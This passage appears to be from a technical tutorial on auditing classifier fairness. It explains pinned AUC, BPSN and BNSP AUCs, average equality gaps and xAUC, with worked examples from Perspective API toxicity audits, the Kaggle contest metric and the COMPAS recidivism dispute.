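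Label shift is the exception, because it can leave the groups' AUCs equal. If a disease is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it, a model that does not use group membership has the same distribution of scores for each label in every group. Its AUCs are then equal, and its score satisfies equalised odds. An ideal model that does use group membership raises the scores of the group with the higher base rate. This score shift leaves the AUCs equal but makes the error rates unequal.

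Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled evaluation to find out how far such differences explain a gap. The auditor chooses a variable and weights everyone in the whole population so that the variable has the same distribution as in the group. The auditor then compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. For Adisa's insurance gap, this could mean giving more weight to patients whose illnesses resemble those of Medicaid patients. If the gap disappeared, the difference in illnesses would explain it. Adisa attributes the gap to differences in patients' complexity between insurers and not to algorithmic bias, but reports no such test.

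The method formally applies to measures that average over individual cases, not to AUC, which averages over pairs of cases. But in simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, controlling for the features affected AUC in much the same way as the other measures.

They also tried the method on US census survey data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. When the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, differences in the features explained much of the performance gaps between groups. When it predicted who had public health insurance, differences in the features generally did not explain the gaps. People with the same features had different chances of coverage depending on their group, so the features left out something relevant. Adding race and ethnicity to the features improved predictions for nearly all groups. The gaps in the two tasks therefore need different responses.

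They advise continuing to report performance by group, adding controlled comparisons and stating the causal assumptions behind the choice of variables. The analysis assumes that the data represent the population where the model will be used and that the labels are accurate. If doctors miss a disease more often in one group, a model can predict the diagnoses perfectly and still underestimate that group's need for treatment. Neither the AUC gap nor the controlled comparison would show this underestimate.

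Real models are not ideal, so an AUC gap may still reveal a problem that developers could fix. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can hide such problems. Under covariate shift, controlling for the features makes the gap disappear for any model that ignores group membership, however bad the model is. If a developer had collected little data on patients with a certain combination of illnesses, and most of those patients belonged to one group, the model would predict poorly for that group. In the controlled evaluation, the gap would appear to come from the illnesses, even though the developer could fix it by collecting more data.

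The glaucoma study shows that part of an AUC gap can be avoidable. Normalising the network's features by group raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.795 to 0.822, while the AUCs for Asian and White patients stayed the same to three decimal places. The scans had not changed, so the original network had not used some of the information in Black patients' scans. A shortage of Black patients in the data is unlikely to be the reason, since the three groups were the same size.

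Better features may close a gap that no model could close with the available ones. The risks of 0.4 and 0.6 in group W are averages over people who look the same on the recorded features. Suppose 37.5% of the people at 0.4 have a risk of 0.9 and the rest have a risk of 0.1, with the proportions reversed among the people at 0.6. A test that distinguished the high-risk people from the low-risk people would then raise the group's AUC from 0.60 to 0.90. In that case, the AUC was 0.60 only because the features that matter for group W had not been measured. The readmission model used no laboratory results, such as measures of kidney function. A developer could add those results and see whether the AUC for Medicaid patients rises before attributing their lower AUC to their complexity.

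## Comparing a group with the background

Raising all of a group's scores by the same amount leaves the group's own AUC and ROC curve unchanged. To detect such a shift, an auditor has to compare the group's cases with cases outside the group. Researchers at Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API, developed several measures for this purpose after their toxicity model gave high scores to harmless comments such as "I am a gay man".

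The model had performed well on its test data. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had audited the human labels in the training data for accuracy, but users still found false positives on comments containing identity terms. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for the cause in a model they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in their test set from the same source, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A model can reduce its errors on such data by treating the word as a sign of toxicity.

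To isolate the effect of single words, Dixon and colleagues wrote templates such as "I hate all ..." and "... people are just like everyone else", with a gap for an identity term. They filled the gaps with about 50 terms to make 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in scores between terms comes from the terms themselves.

### Pinned AUC

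Dixon and colleagues used a simulation to show why the usual AUCs are not enough. In it, a model scores three groups of comments, which contain the words "tall", "average" and "short" respectively. The model gives much higher scores to comments with "short", whether they are toxic or not. The AUC within each group is 0.93, so comparing the within-group AUCs does not reveal the problem. The AUC on all the comments together is only 0.79, but this figure does not show which group is affected or even that the problem involves groups.

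To compute the proposed measure, pinned AUC, an auditor builds a new dataset for each group, half from that group and half from a random sample of all comments, and calculates the AUC on it. The pinned AUC is 0.84 for "tall", 0.84 for "average" and 0.79 for "short", so the lowest value belongs to the group with the inflated scores. The other two values are also well below 0.93, because the random sample includes "short" comments. A single pinned AUC is therefore hard to interpret without the values for other groups.

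Dixon and colleagues used pinned AUC to test a remedy. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, choosing them to balance the terms that appeared too often in toxic comments. For each term, they took the absolute difference between its pinned AUC and the AUC on all the template sentences. The sum of these differences fell by 36%. A similar sum for false positive rates fell by 29%, and one for false negative rates by 16%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages reduced none of the three sums.

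On ordinary Wikipedia comments, the AUC hardly changed, at 0.960 for the original model and 0.959 for the corrected one.

### Why its authors advised against it

Two years later, all five of the measure's inventors co-wrote *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which argues against using it on ordinary data. Pinned AUC, like the overall AUC, is a weighted average of four AUCs. Its weights depend on the balance of positives and negatives in each half of the pinned dataset. Making the two halves equal in size fixes the group's share of the cases but not its share of the positives or of the negatives.

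In the shifted-group example, suppose that half of the group's comments and half of the background's are abusive, and that the random sample comes from the background alone. Each of the four AUCs then has a weight of 25%, and the pinned AUC is 0.897. Removing comments from the group changes this value even though the model's scores stay the same. If half of the group's civil comments are deleted, two-thirds of the remainder are abusive. The weight of the lowest AUC, 0.760 for background positives against group negatives, falls to 17%, and the pinned AUC rises to 0.915. Deleting half of the group's abusive comments instead would lower the pinned AUC to 0.877.

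Borkan and colleagues did the same with an early version of Perspective and the template sentences. They deleted a random half of the harmless sentences among the 1,514 containing "gay", and averaged the results over 100 such deletions. The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91. The value for "lesbian" was 0.91 before and after, so deleting test sentences alone made the model look no worse for "gay" than for "lesbian".

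If a word appears mostly in toxic comments in both the training and test data, this distortion makes pinned AUC understate the bias against the groups most likely to suffer from it.

### Three AUCs and two gaps

The replacement, from Borkan and colleagues' other 2019 paper on measuring unintended bias, reports the component AUCs separately. An auditor computes three for each group:

| Measure | Positives | Negatives | Value in the shifted-group example | A low value points to |
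|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Group | Group | 0.921 | Poor ranking within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Background | Group | 0.760 | False alarms in the group |
| BNSP AUC | Group | Background | 0.983 | Missed cases in the group |

Subgroup AUC is another name for the within-group AUC. BPSN ("background positive, subgroup negative") and BNSP ("background negative, subgroup positive") are cross-group AUCs.

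AUC can be converted into error rates because it equals one minus an average false positive rate (FPR). If a site sets its threshold just below the score of each abusive background comment in turn, the FPR averages 24% (1 − 0.760) for the group and 7.9% for the background. If the site instead sets its threshold just above the score of each civil background comment in turn, it misses an average of 1.7% of the group's abusive comments and 7.9% of the background's. Both calculations use the same threshold for the group and the background, as a website with a single cut-off does.

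A BPSN AUC of 0.760 shows a shift here because the AUC within the background is 0.921. A model that ranked comments badly everywhere would have a low BPSN AUC for every group, even if it treated no group differently. Auditors therefore need to compare the BPSN AUC with the within-background AUC.

Neither cross-group AUC depends on the group's size or base rate, because one of the two sets, the group or the background, supplies all the positives and the other supplies all the negatives. Both still depend on what the background contains. Adding many mildly abusive, low-scoring comments to the background would lower every group's BPSN AUC, so values from different test sets are hard to compare.

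The other two measures compare cases with the same true label. The positive average equality gap (positive AEG) is

$$\text{positive AEG} = \frac{1}{2} - P(\text{background positive outscores group positive})$$

The negative AEG has the same formula with negatives in place of positives. Both range from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means neither the group nor the background tends to score higher. "Positive" and "negative" refer to the true label, not the sign of the result. A negative AEG above zero means the group's harmless comments tend to score higher than other harmless comments, which makes false alarms more likely. A positive AEG below zero means the group's toxic comments tend to score lower than other toxic comments, so the model is more likely to miss them.

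In the shifted-group example, an abusive background comment outscores an abusive group comment with probability 0.24. The probability is the same for civil comments, so both AEGs are 0.26. Borkan and colleagues also define the AEG as an integral of the difference between two TPRs and call the two definitions equivalent. However, their integral subtracts the group's TPR from the background's, which would give −0.26. Their published values have the sign given by the probability definition.

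An AEG is also an average difference in error rates. If the site sets its threshold at the score of each civil background comment in turn, the group's FPR is 26 points higher than the background's on average. Few sites would use most of these thresholds, because they give the background an average FPR of 50%. At a threshold of 0.718, which catches 90% of the background's abuse, the difference is 37 points.

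An AEG of zero is weak evidence of equal treatment. Borkan and colleagues prove that equal TPRs at every threshold make the positive AEG zero, but a positive AEG of zero guarantees equal TPRs at only one intermediate threshold. Differences in the group's favour at some thresholds can cancel differences against it at others, as they can in the AUC gap.

### Seven patterns of scores

Borkan and colleagues simulated seven ways in which a group's scores can differ from the background's, and calculated all five measures for each:

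| Pattern in the group's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Slightly higher | 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| B. Much higher | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C. Much higher, with more positives than negatives | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D. Much lower | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| E. Positives and negatives closer together | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.48 | 0.48 |
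| F. More spread out, without overlap | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| G. More spread out, with overlap | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.03 |

In pattern A, one threshold can still separate almost all toxic comments from harmless ones in both the group and the background, so the three AUCs are close to 1. Only the AEGs reveal the shift. They measure it relative to the spread of the scores, so they can be large even when the shift is tiny. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift of 0.02 would produce an AEG of 0.42. Borkan and colleagues accept that pattern A may not be a problem in every use.

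The shift in pattern B is large enough for harmless group comments to score higher than toxic background comments, and the BPSN AUC falls to 0.76. The AEGs rise only from 0.42 to their limit of 0.5, so any further shift would leave them unchanged while still lowering the BPSN AUC. Pattern C has the same shift as pattern B but a different ratio of positives to negatives. All five values stay the same, although Pinned AUC would have changed.

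Pattern D is the reverse of B. Its low BNSP AUC and two AEGs of −0.5 show that a threshold suited to the background would miss toxic comments in the group.

In pattern E, the model is worse at telling toxic from harmless comments within the group. The group's toxic comments score lower than the background's and its harmless comments score higher, so the AEGs have opposite signs. Comparing the signs helps to distinguish a shift in all the group's scores from poor separation within the group.

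None of the five measures detects pattern F. In this pattern, the group's toxic and harmless scores don't overlap and have the same averages as the background's, but they vary more. Suppose harmless comments average 0.2 and toxic ones 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.03 in the background and 0.1 in the group. All three AUCs are practically 1 and both AEGs are zero. A threshold of 0.5 works well for everyone. But at 0.7 the site misses 16% of the group's toxic comments and almost none of the background's, and at 0.3 it holds back 16% of the group's harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues recommend more sensitive measures where this matters. The simplest are the group error rates at the threshold in use.

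When the scores spread far enough to overlap, as in pattern G, the subgroup AUC drops to 0.92. The AEGs stay close to zero because the group's scores are as likely to be above the background's as below them.

### Two early versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to the first version of Perspective's toxicity model and to the sixth, which Jigsaw had built with extra harmless training data like those in the Wikipedia experiment. These are some of the results on the 77,000 template sentences:

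| Term | Version | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Positive AEG | Negative AEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 1 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| homosexual | 6 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| gay | 1 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| gay | 6 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 1 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 6 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
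| black | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| black | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | −0.18 | −0.26 |
| straight | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −0.21 | −0.17 |

The first version of the model scored a harmless sentence containing the word "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. Yet when it compared only sentences containing "homosexual", it almost always scored the toxic ones above the harmless ones.

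The BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose to 0.91 in the sixth version, but the negative AEG fell only from 0.50 to 0.45. Harmless sentences with the word still outscored about 95% of other harmless sentences. Their scores had fallen below those of most toxic sentences, so a well-chosen threshold would produce fewer false alarms. But a site with a low threshold could still hold back many more of them than of other harmless sentences. The negative AEG for "black" grew.

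The error was in the opposite direction for "straight". Both AEGs were below zero and the BNSP AUC was 0.94 in the first version, so the model was somewhat more likely to miss toxic sentences about straight people.

The templates are short and simple, and someone had to choose the terms in advance. For a more realistic test, Borkan and colleagues assembled 1.8 million comments from online discussions. Raters judged the toxicity of every comment, and for 450,000 of them they also recorded which genders, religions, ethnicities, sexual orientations and disabilities the comment referred to. Raters can recognise that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people, which a search for particular words might miss. The base rates differed widely. Of all comments, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning gay people.

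Both versions of Perspective performed worse on these comments than on the templates, and the results varied more between groups. BPSN AUCs were generally lower than BNSP AUCs, so false alarms were the greater problem. The bias towards toxicity was strongest for groups that people often attack online, such as black, gay and Jewish people, and weakest for men, Christians and Asians.

Negative AEGs tended to be above zero and positive AEGs below it, as in pattern E. Borkan and colleagues stress the upward shift in the scores of harmless comments. Positive AEGs below zero mean that toxic comments mentioning these groups tended to score lower than other toxic comments, so a site with a high threshold could protect those groups less well from abuse.

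The second version improved on the first mainly for comments under 100 characters. Jigsaw had added most of its extra training data at that length because the imbalance was greatest there. In the first version, the scores of short toxic and harmless comments about gay people overlapped almost completely. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Even among short comments, results for black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless comments about either group.

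These results describe models from 2019 and earlier. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective. It criticises Jigsaw for retraining the model without publishing a change log or letting researchers choose a fixed version, and cites a 2023 study that rescored a well-known set of prompts and found that Perspective rated 49% fewer of them toxic than before. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February 2026 and will close Perspective at the end of December. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers will still be able to calculate BPSN and BNSP AUCs for the final model on those datasets that record both toxicity and the groups mentioned.

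### The Kaggle score

Jigsaw released its labelled comments in a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Jigsaw's slides for Data Council, a data engineering conference. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the data, *jigsaw unintended bias*, lists 1,804,874 training comments and two test sets of 97,320 each. Ranking so many entries required a single number, although Borkan and colleagues had warned that a single measure can hide important information.

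The contest combined the groups' values with a generalised mean, which gives low values more influence than an ordinary average does:

$$M = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N} m_s^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here N is the number of groups, m_s is one of the AUCs for group s, and p is −5. The grading code in MLE-bench, which recreates Kaggle contests to test AI systems, uses nine groups: men, women, gay people, Christians, Jews, Muslims, black people, white people and people with mental illness. It calculates M separately for the subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs, then averages the three results and the overall AUC with equal weight.

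If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.91 and the generalised mean is 0.83, so the exponent penalises a very bad result. It has little effect when the worst group is closer to the rest. If the ninth group has an AUC of 0.85, the two averages are 0.939 and 0.935. Raising that group's BPSN AUC from 0.85 to 0.95 would add only about 0.004 to the final score, about the same as raising the overall AUC by 0.015.

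The contest score is closely related to pinned AUC. With only one group, its four equal weights would give the pinned AUC of a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives, apart from small differences in how the two measures define the background. Fixing the weights removes the distortion caused by class balance, but a high BNSP AUC can still offset a low BPSN AUC in the total.

Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, rejected pinned AUC for the contest data because the groups' base rates differed too much. About 20% of the comments mentioning black people were toxic, compared with 6% of those mentioning Christians. The researchers trained a network to predict both a comment's toxicity and the identities it mentions, and gave non-toxic comments that mention an identity three times the usual weight. The network's overall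 AUC was 0.971, barely above the best alternative's 0.970, but its BPSN AUCs for comments about gay, black, Muslim and Jewish people were about 5–7% higher.

The generalised mean can hide differences too. The best model for detecting hateful and offensive posts in *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) had a generalised mean of about 0.81 for the subgroup AUCs, but its subgroup AUC for posts about Asians was only about 0.7. Mathew and colleagues advise researchers to look at the results for each community.

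### Recent audits of moderation systems

Pinned AUC is still in use. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used it to audit five commercial moderation services, six years after its inventors had recommended the alternatives. They made half of each group's test comments hateful, which answers the objection about class balance. On comments from the same source as the Kaggle data, the lowest and highest pinned AUCs among eight groups were:

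| Service | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.85 (LGBTQIA+) | 0.96 (disabled people) |
| Google | 0.45 (disabled people) | 0.73 (Latinx and Asian people: 0.73 and 0.72) |
| Microsoft | 0.58 (black people) | 0.73 (women) |
| OpenAI | 0.72 (LGBTQIA+) | 0.87 (Latinx people) |
| Perspective | 0.86 (LGBTQIA+) | 0.98 (Latinx people) |

These rankings depend heavily on the test set. On posts from HateXplain, OpenAI's service had its highest pinned AUC, 0.95, for LGBTQIA+ people. An auditor with only one of the two datasets could conclude that the service treats LGBTQIA+ people best or worst, depending on which one they had.

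Even on balanced data, a pinned AUC does not show which kind of error a group suffers. Google's service had a pinned AUC of 0.49 for Jewish people on ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements that often express hatred without slurs. It flagged 385 of the 400 statements about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged at least 185. Perspective made the opposite error on ToxiGen as a whole. Its AUC was 0.83, but at the threshold used it missed 75% of the toxic statements and flagged only 1% of the harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues reported false positive and false negative rates alongside the pinned AUCs, and those rates show which kind of error each service made.

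*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of Twitch's AutoMod, reports precision and recall for each target group instead of AUC. It treats AutoMod as a set of filters that decide whether to block a message. Users experience these decisions, but the decisions show the system's behaviour only at its available settings. BPSN and BNSP AUCs require scores, which outside auditors can't always obtain.

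### When the labels are wrong

All of these measures treat the labels in the test data as correct. Borkan and colleagues call this a significant assumption that does not hold in every use. They tried to reduce the risk of wrong labels by testing on templates whose labels were clear by design and on comments that many raters had judged.

If the raters share the model's bias, an audit can favour the biased model. Suppose a group has 20 toxic comments and 100 harmless ones, and the raters wrongly label 20 of the harmless ones as toxic. A model that repeats their mistakes can have subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUCs of 1. A model that scores every comment correctly gives the 20 mislabelled comments the same low scores as other harmless comments. Half of the group's comments labelled toxic then rank no better than chance against comments labelled harmless, so the model's subgroup and BNSP AUCs are both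 0.75. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the accurate model misses abuse.

Raters often disagree about what counts as abuse. Three people labelled each of the 20,148 posts in HateXplain as hateful, offensive or normal, and their agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Mathew and colleagues left out the 919 posts for which each rater chose a different label. Their results therefore exclude some of the hardest cases, where a group's treatment may matter most.

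Hartmann, Tonneau and their co-authors point out that Jigsaw did not document who Perspective's annotators were. An outside researcher can measure a difference between groups but cannot tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they saw.

Comparisons can rely less on labels if only the group in a sentence is changed. *Lost in Moderation* compares the scores within 34 pairs of neutral sentences, written to differ only in the identity term. This requires no judgement about how toxic a real comment is, although both sentences in a pair must carry the same meaning. It also avoids the problem that one group's test comments may include more borderline cases than another's.

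### Who is mentioned and who writes

Dixon and colleagues defined groups by the words in a comment because websites seldom have demographic information about their users. A gay man's comment about gardening therefore belongs to the background, while an insult aimed at gay men belongs to the group. A low BPSN AUC shows that harmless comments about gay people are at risk of being flagged, but it does not measure how often the model flags comments by gay people.

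The difference matters for African-American English, which Perspective flagged too often, according to Hartmann and colleagues. If a harmless comment in that dialect mentions no identity, it is part of the background for every group in the Kaggle data. A high score for that comment will not lower any group's BPSN AUC. It can instead lower other groups' BNSP AUCs, because the comment is a background negative that outscores some of their toxic comments. An auditor might then suspect that the model misses abuse against those groups, when the actual fault is a false alarm against a speaker of the dialect.

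Reclaimed slurs cause a related problem, because a word that is abusive from a stranger may be friendly between members of the group it describes. Perspective received only the text, so it gave the same score in either case. Raters who see only the text may also label the friendly use as abusive, and the audit would then count the model's false alarm as a correct detection.

The formulas work for any definition of a group. A platform that knows which dialect its users write in, or whose users volunteer demographic information, could calculate BPSN and BNSP AUCs by the author's group. It would need to collect sensitive information about its users and get labels from people who understand the dialect and the context.

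Whether a false alarm harms the commenter also depends on what the site does with the score. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a model that scores comments containing "gay" too highly. If the site removes high-scoring comments, people will find it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same comments may appear sooner than others, delaying people who wrote about something else.

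## Ranking errors between groups and the xAUC measure

Many scores are used to rank people without a fixed threshold. Doctors use the MELD score to prioritize patients with liver disease for transplants, and how far down the list the doctors get depends on how many livers become available. *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that women ranked by MELD are less likely than men to receive a liver within three years. Kallus and Zhou give further examples: lenders that set interest rates by predicted risk, cities that decide what to inspect or repair first, and justice services that offer more support to people with a higher risk of reoffending.

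A patient in a queue can lose a place to someone from another group. Within-group AUCs leave out all comparisons between patients from different groups, which is why *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) warns that comparing these AUCs can mislead.

### The cross-ROC curve and xAUC

The cross-ROC curve, or xROC curve, takes its two rates from different groups. For every common threshold, it plots the TPR of group a against the FPR of group b. The area under it is the cross-group AUC:

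$$\text{xAUC}(a,b) = P(\text{random positive of } a \text{ outscores random negative of } b)$$

The xAUC disparity is xAUC(a,b) − xAUC(b,a). With only two groups, the two xAUCs are the same as the BNSP and BPSN AUCs. In the shifted-group example, they are 0.983 and 0.760, so the disparity is 0.223.

Whether a disparity helps or harms a group depends on what a high score leads to. An upward shift in a group's scores harms the group in an abuse filter but helps it when a high score leads to a loan. The group's creditworthy members are then more likely to outrank the other group's bad risks, and its bad risks are more likely to outrank the other group's creditworthy members.

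xAUC suits cases where people with higher scores get more of a benefit, such as hours of counselling. Converting scores to hours does not change the xAUCs. However, xAUC gives every pair equal weight. If only ten livers are available, mistakes near the bottom of the list lower the xAUC without affecting who gets a transplant.

Kallus and Zhou also define balanced variants, which compare one group with everyone:

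$$\text{xAUC}^1(a) = P(\text{random positive of } a \text{ outscores random negative of any group})$$

$$\text{xAUC}^0(a) = P(\text{random positive of any group outscores random negative of } a)$$

A gap between groups in xAUC¹ means that one group's positives rank too low more often than the other's, and a gap in xAUC⁰ means that one group's negatives rank too high more often. Unlike xAUC, these variants depend on the mix of groups. In the shifted-group example, the gap in xAUC¹ is 0.07 if the shifted group has 10% of the negatives and 0.11 if it has half.

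With more than two groups, an auditor can compare each group with all the others combined, as *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* does, or report the largest disparity between any two groups. Cui and colleagues point out that there may be no single most favoured group, because members of group A can tend to outrank those of group B, members of B those of group C, and members of C those of A.

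### The dispute over COMPAS

Kallus and Zhou developed xAUC partly in response to the argument over COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compares the scores, which run from 1 to 10, with new arrests over the following two years. It counts everyone labelled medium or high risk, with a score of 5 or more, as flagged:

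| Defendants | Flagged, among those who reoffended | Flagged, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1,369 of 1,901 (72%) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) |
| White | 505 of 966 (52%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |

Northpointe objected that counting the medium-risk label inflated the false positive rate. When ProPublica counted only the high-risk label, the relative gap between Black and white defendants grew. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be labeled high-risk.

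The company's defence also relied on what it called accuracy equity. The argument has three premises:

1. AUC measures how accurately a score separates people who will reoffend from people who will not.
2. COMPAS has nearly the same AUC for Black and white defendants.
3. A score that is equally accurate for two groups treats them fairly.

If all three are true, COMPAS is fair to both groups despite the unequal error rates.

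The AUCs were close. ProPublica's measure of ranking accuracy, a version of AUC that accounts for the time until a new arrest, was 62.5% for white defendants and 62.3% for Black defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* objects that the company hid differences between the ROC curves by drawing smooth curves from scores with only ten possible values. That objection concerns the shape of the curves, and the areas under them remain much the same.

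The argument fails because the AUCs in the second premise measure accuracy only within each race, while the third premise needs a measure of how the score treats everyone. Courts apply the same labels to all defendants. ProPublica's counts also give the cross-group figures. When a score has only two values, its AUC is (1 + TPR − FPR)/2, and the two rates can come from different groups:

| Person who reoffended | Person who did not | AUC of the two labels |
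|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0.636 |
| White | White | 0.644 |
| Black | White | 0.743 |
| White | Black | 0.537 |

The labels separate reoffenders from others about equally well within each race, but they do little better than a coin toss at telling a white reoffender from a Black person who did not reoffend. The reoffender has the worse label in 29% of these pairs, the better label in 21%, and the same label in the rest. The equal AUCs and the unequal error rates come from the same counts, so the two sides disagreed about which figures matter for fairness.

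The US Justice Department later used the equal-AUC argument for PATTERN, a tool that sorts federal prisoners by risk and affects how they can earn credit towards early release. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023) quotes a 2020 report in which the department called PATTERN "a neutral assessment tool" because its AUCs for different racial groups were nearly equal. The department has also changed PATTERN's thresholds, partly to reduce racial disparities. Changing a threshold does not change any AUC, so the AUCs could not have revealed the disparities or shown whether the change reduced them.

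An AUC also does not determine how reliable a high-risk label is. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates that for a tool with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of high-risk labels are correct when half of the people have the predicted outcome, 25% when a tenth do, and 10% when 3% do. PATTERN produces separate scores for general and violent reoffending. In its development data, 45% of released prisoners reoffended and 15% reoffended violently.

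### Kallus and Zhou's reanalysis

Kallus and Zhou repeated the COMPAS comparison with a more detailed score. They trained their own logistic regression on the data for 6,167 defendants, so their results describe a model similar to COMPAS rather than COMPAS itself. They count a person who did not reoffend as a positive case, so a high score is good for the defendant.

They ran the same analysis on three other datasets. Each xAUC in the table is the chance that a positive from the group named outscores a negative from the other group:

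| Data | Positive case | Group | Within-group AUC | xAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Did not reoffend | Black | 0.737 | 0.604 |
| COMPAS | Did not reoffend | White | 0.701 | 0.813 |
| Adult (US census) | Earns over $50,000 | Black | 0.923 | 0.865 |
| Adult (US census) | Earns over $50,000 | White | 0.898 | 0.944 |
| Framingham (heart study) | Develops heart disease within ten years | Men | 0.768 | 0.795 |
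| Framingham (heart study) | Develops heart disease within ten years | Women | 0.768 | 0.737 |
| German credit | Does not default | Under 25 | 0.726 | 0.708 |
| German credit | Does not default | 25 and over | 0.788 | 0.802 |

In the COMPAS data, the model gave a Black person who did not reoffend a lower risk score than a white person who did in 60% of pairs. It gave a white person who did not reoffend a lower risk score than a Black person who did in 81% of pairs. The within-group AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants, so an auditor who compared only the within-group figures might have concluded that the model worked better for them.

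The xAUC disparity of 0.21 and the smaller one in the Adult data are each about seven times their standard errors. The disparity in the Framingham data is about 2.4 times its standard error. The German credit data cover only 1,000 people, and the disparity there could be due to chance.

Kallus and Zhou also trained RankBoost, an algorithm designed to rank positives above negatives. Its xAUCs on the COMPAS data were 0.599 and 0.827, so training a model specifically to rank well did not remove the disparity.

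An average can hide large differences between individuals. For each Black defendant who did not reoffend, Kallus and Zhou calculated the share of white reoffenders whom that person outscored, and the shares varied widely. Fifteen white reoffenders had better scores than nearly all the Black defendants who did not reoffend, and a developer could start looking for faults in the model with those cases.

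The balanced variants are less informative here. Among people who did not reoffend, xAUC¹ was 0.698 for Black and 0.781 for white defendants. Among reoffenders, xAUC⁰ was 0.766 for Black and 0.641 for white defendants. Because the gap is larger among reoffenders, Kallus and Zhou suggest that the disparity comes mainly from scoring white reoffenders too low. The evidence for this interpretation is weak. If each race made up half of the reoffenders and half of the others, the difference between the two gaps would equal the gap in within-group AUC, which is 0.036, less than twice its standard error.

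It is unclear which outcome Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS analysis used and whom it counted as Black. They describe the negatives as violent reoffenders, but their sample (6,167 people) is close in size to ProPublica's sample for reoffending of any kind (6,172), not its sample for violent reoffending (4,020). ProPublica's larger sample included about 900 people who were neither Black nor white. The balanced values imply that the group labelled Black contained about 71% of the reoffenders and 62% of the others. Those shares match ProPublica's counts for all non-white defendants, so "Black" probably means "not white" here.

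### Disparities without errors in the scores

An xAUC disparity does not necessarily mean the scores are wrong. Suppose half the people in group A have a true risk of 0.8 and half have 0.4, while in group B half have 0.6 and half have 0.2. The base rates are 60% and 40%. A model that gives everyone their true risk as a score is calibrated within both groups.

These are the scores of the positives and negatives in each group:

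| Cases | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A positives | 2/3 at 0.8 | 1/3 at 0.4 |
| Group A negatives | 1/4 at 0.8 | 3/4 at 0.4 |
| Group B positives | 3/4 at 0.6 | 1/4 at 0.2 |
| Group B negatives | 1/3 at 0.6 | 2/3 at 0.2 |

Within each group, a random positive outscores a random negative with probability 1/2, and the two tie with probability 5/12. With ties counted as half, both within-group AUCs are 0.708.

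A positive from A outscores every negative from B if it scores 0.8, and two-thirds of them if it scores 0.4, so the chance that it outscores a random negative from B is 2/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.889. A positive from B outscores a negative from A only when the positive scores 0.6 and the negative scores 0.4, which has a chance of 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.563. The xAUC disparity is therefore 0.326, even though every score is exactly right.

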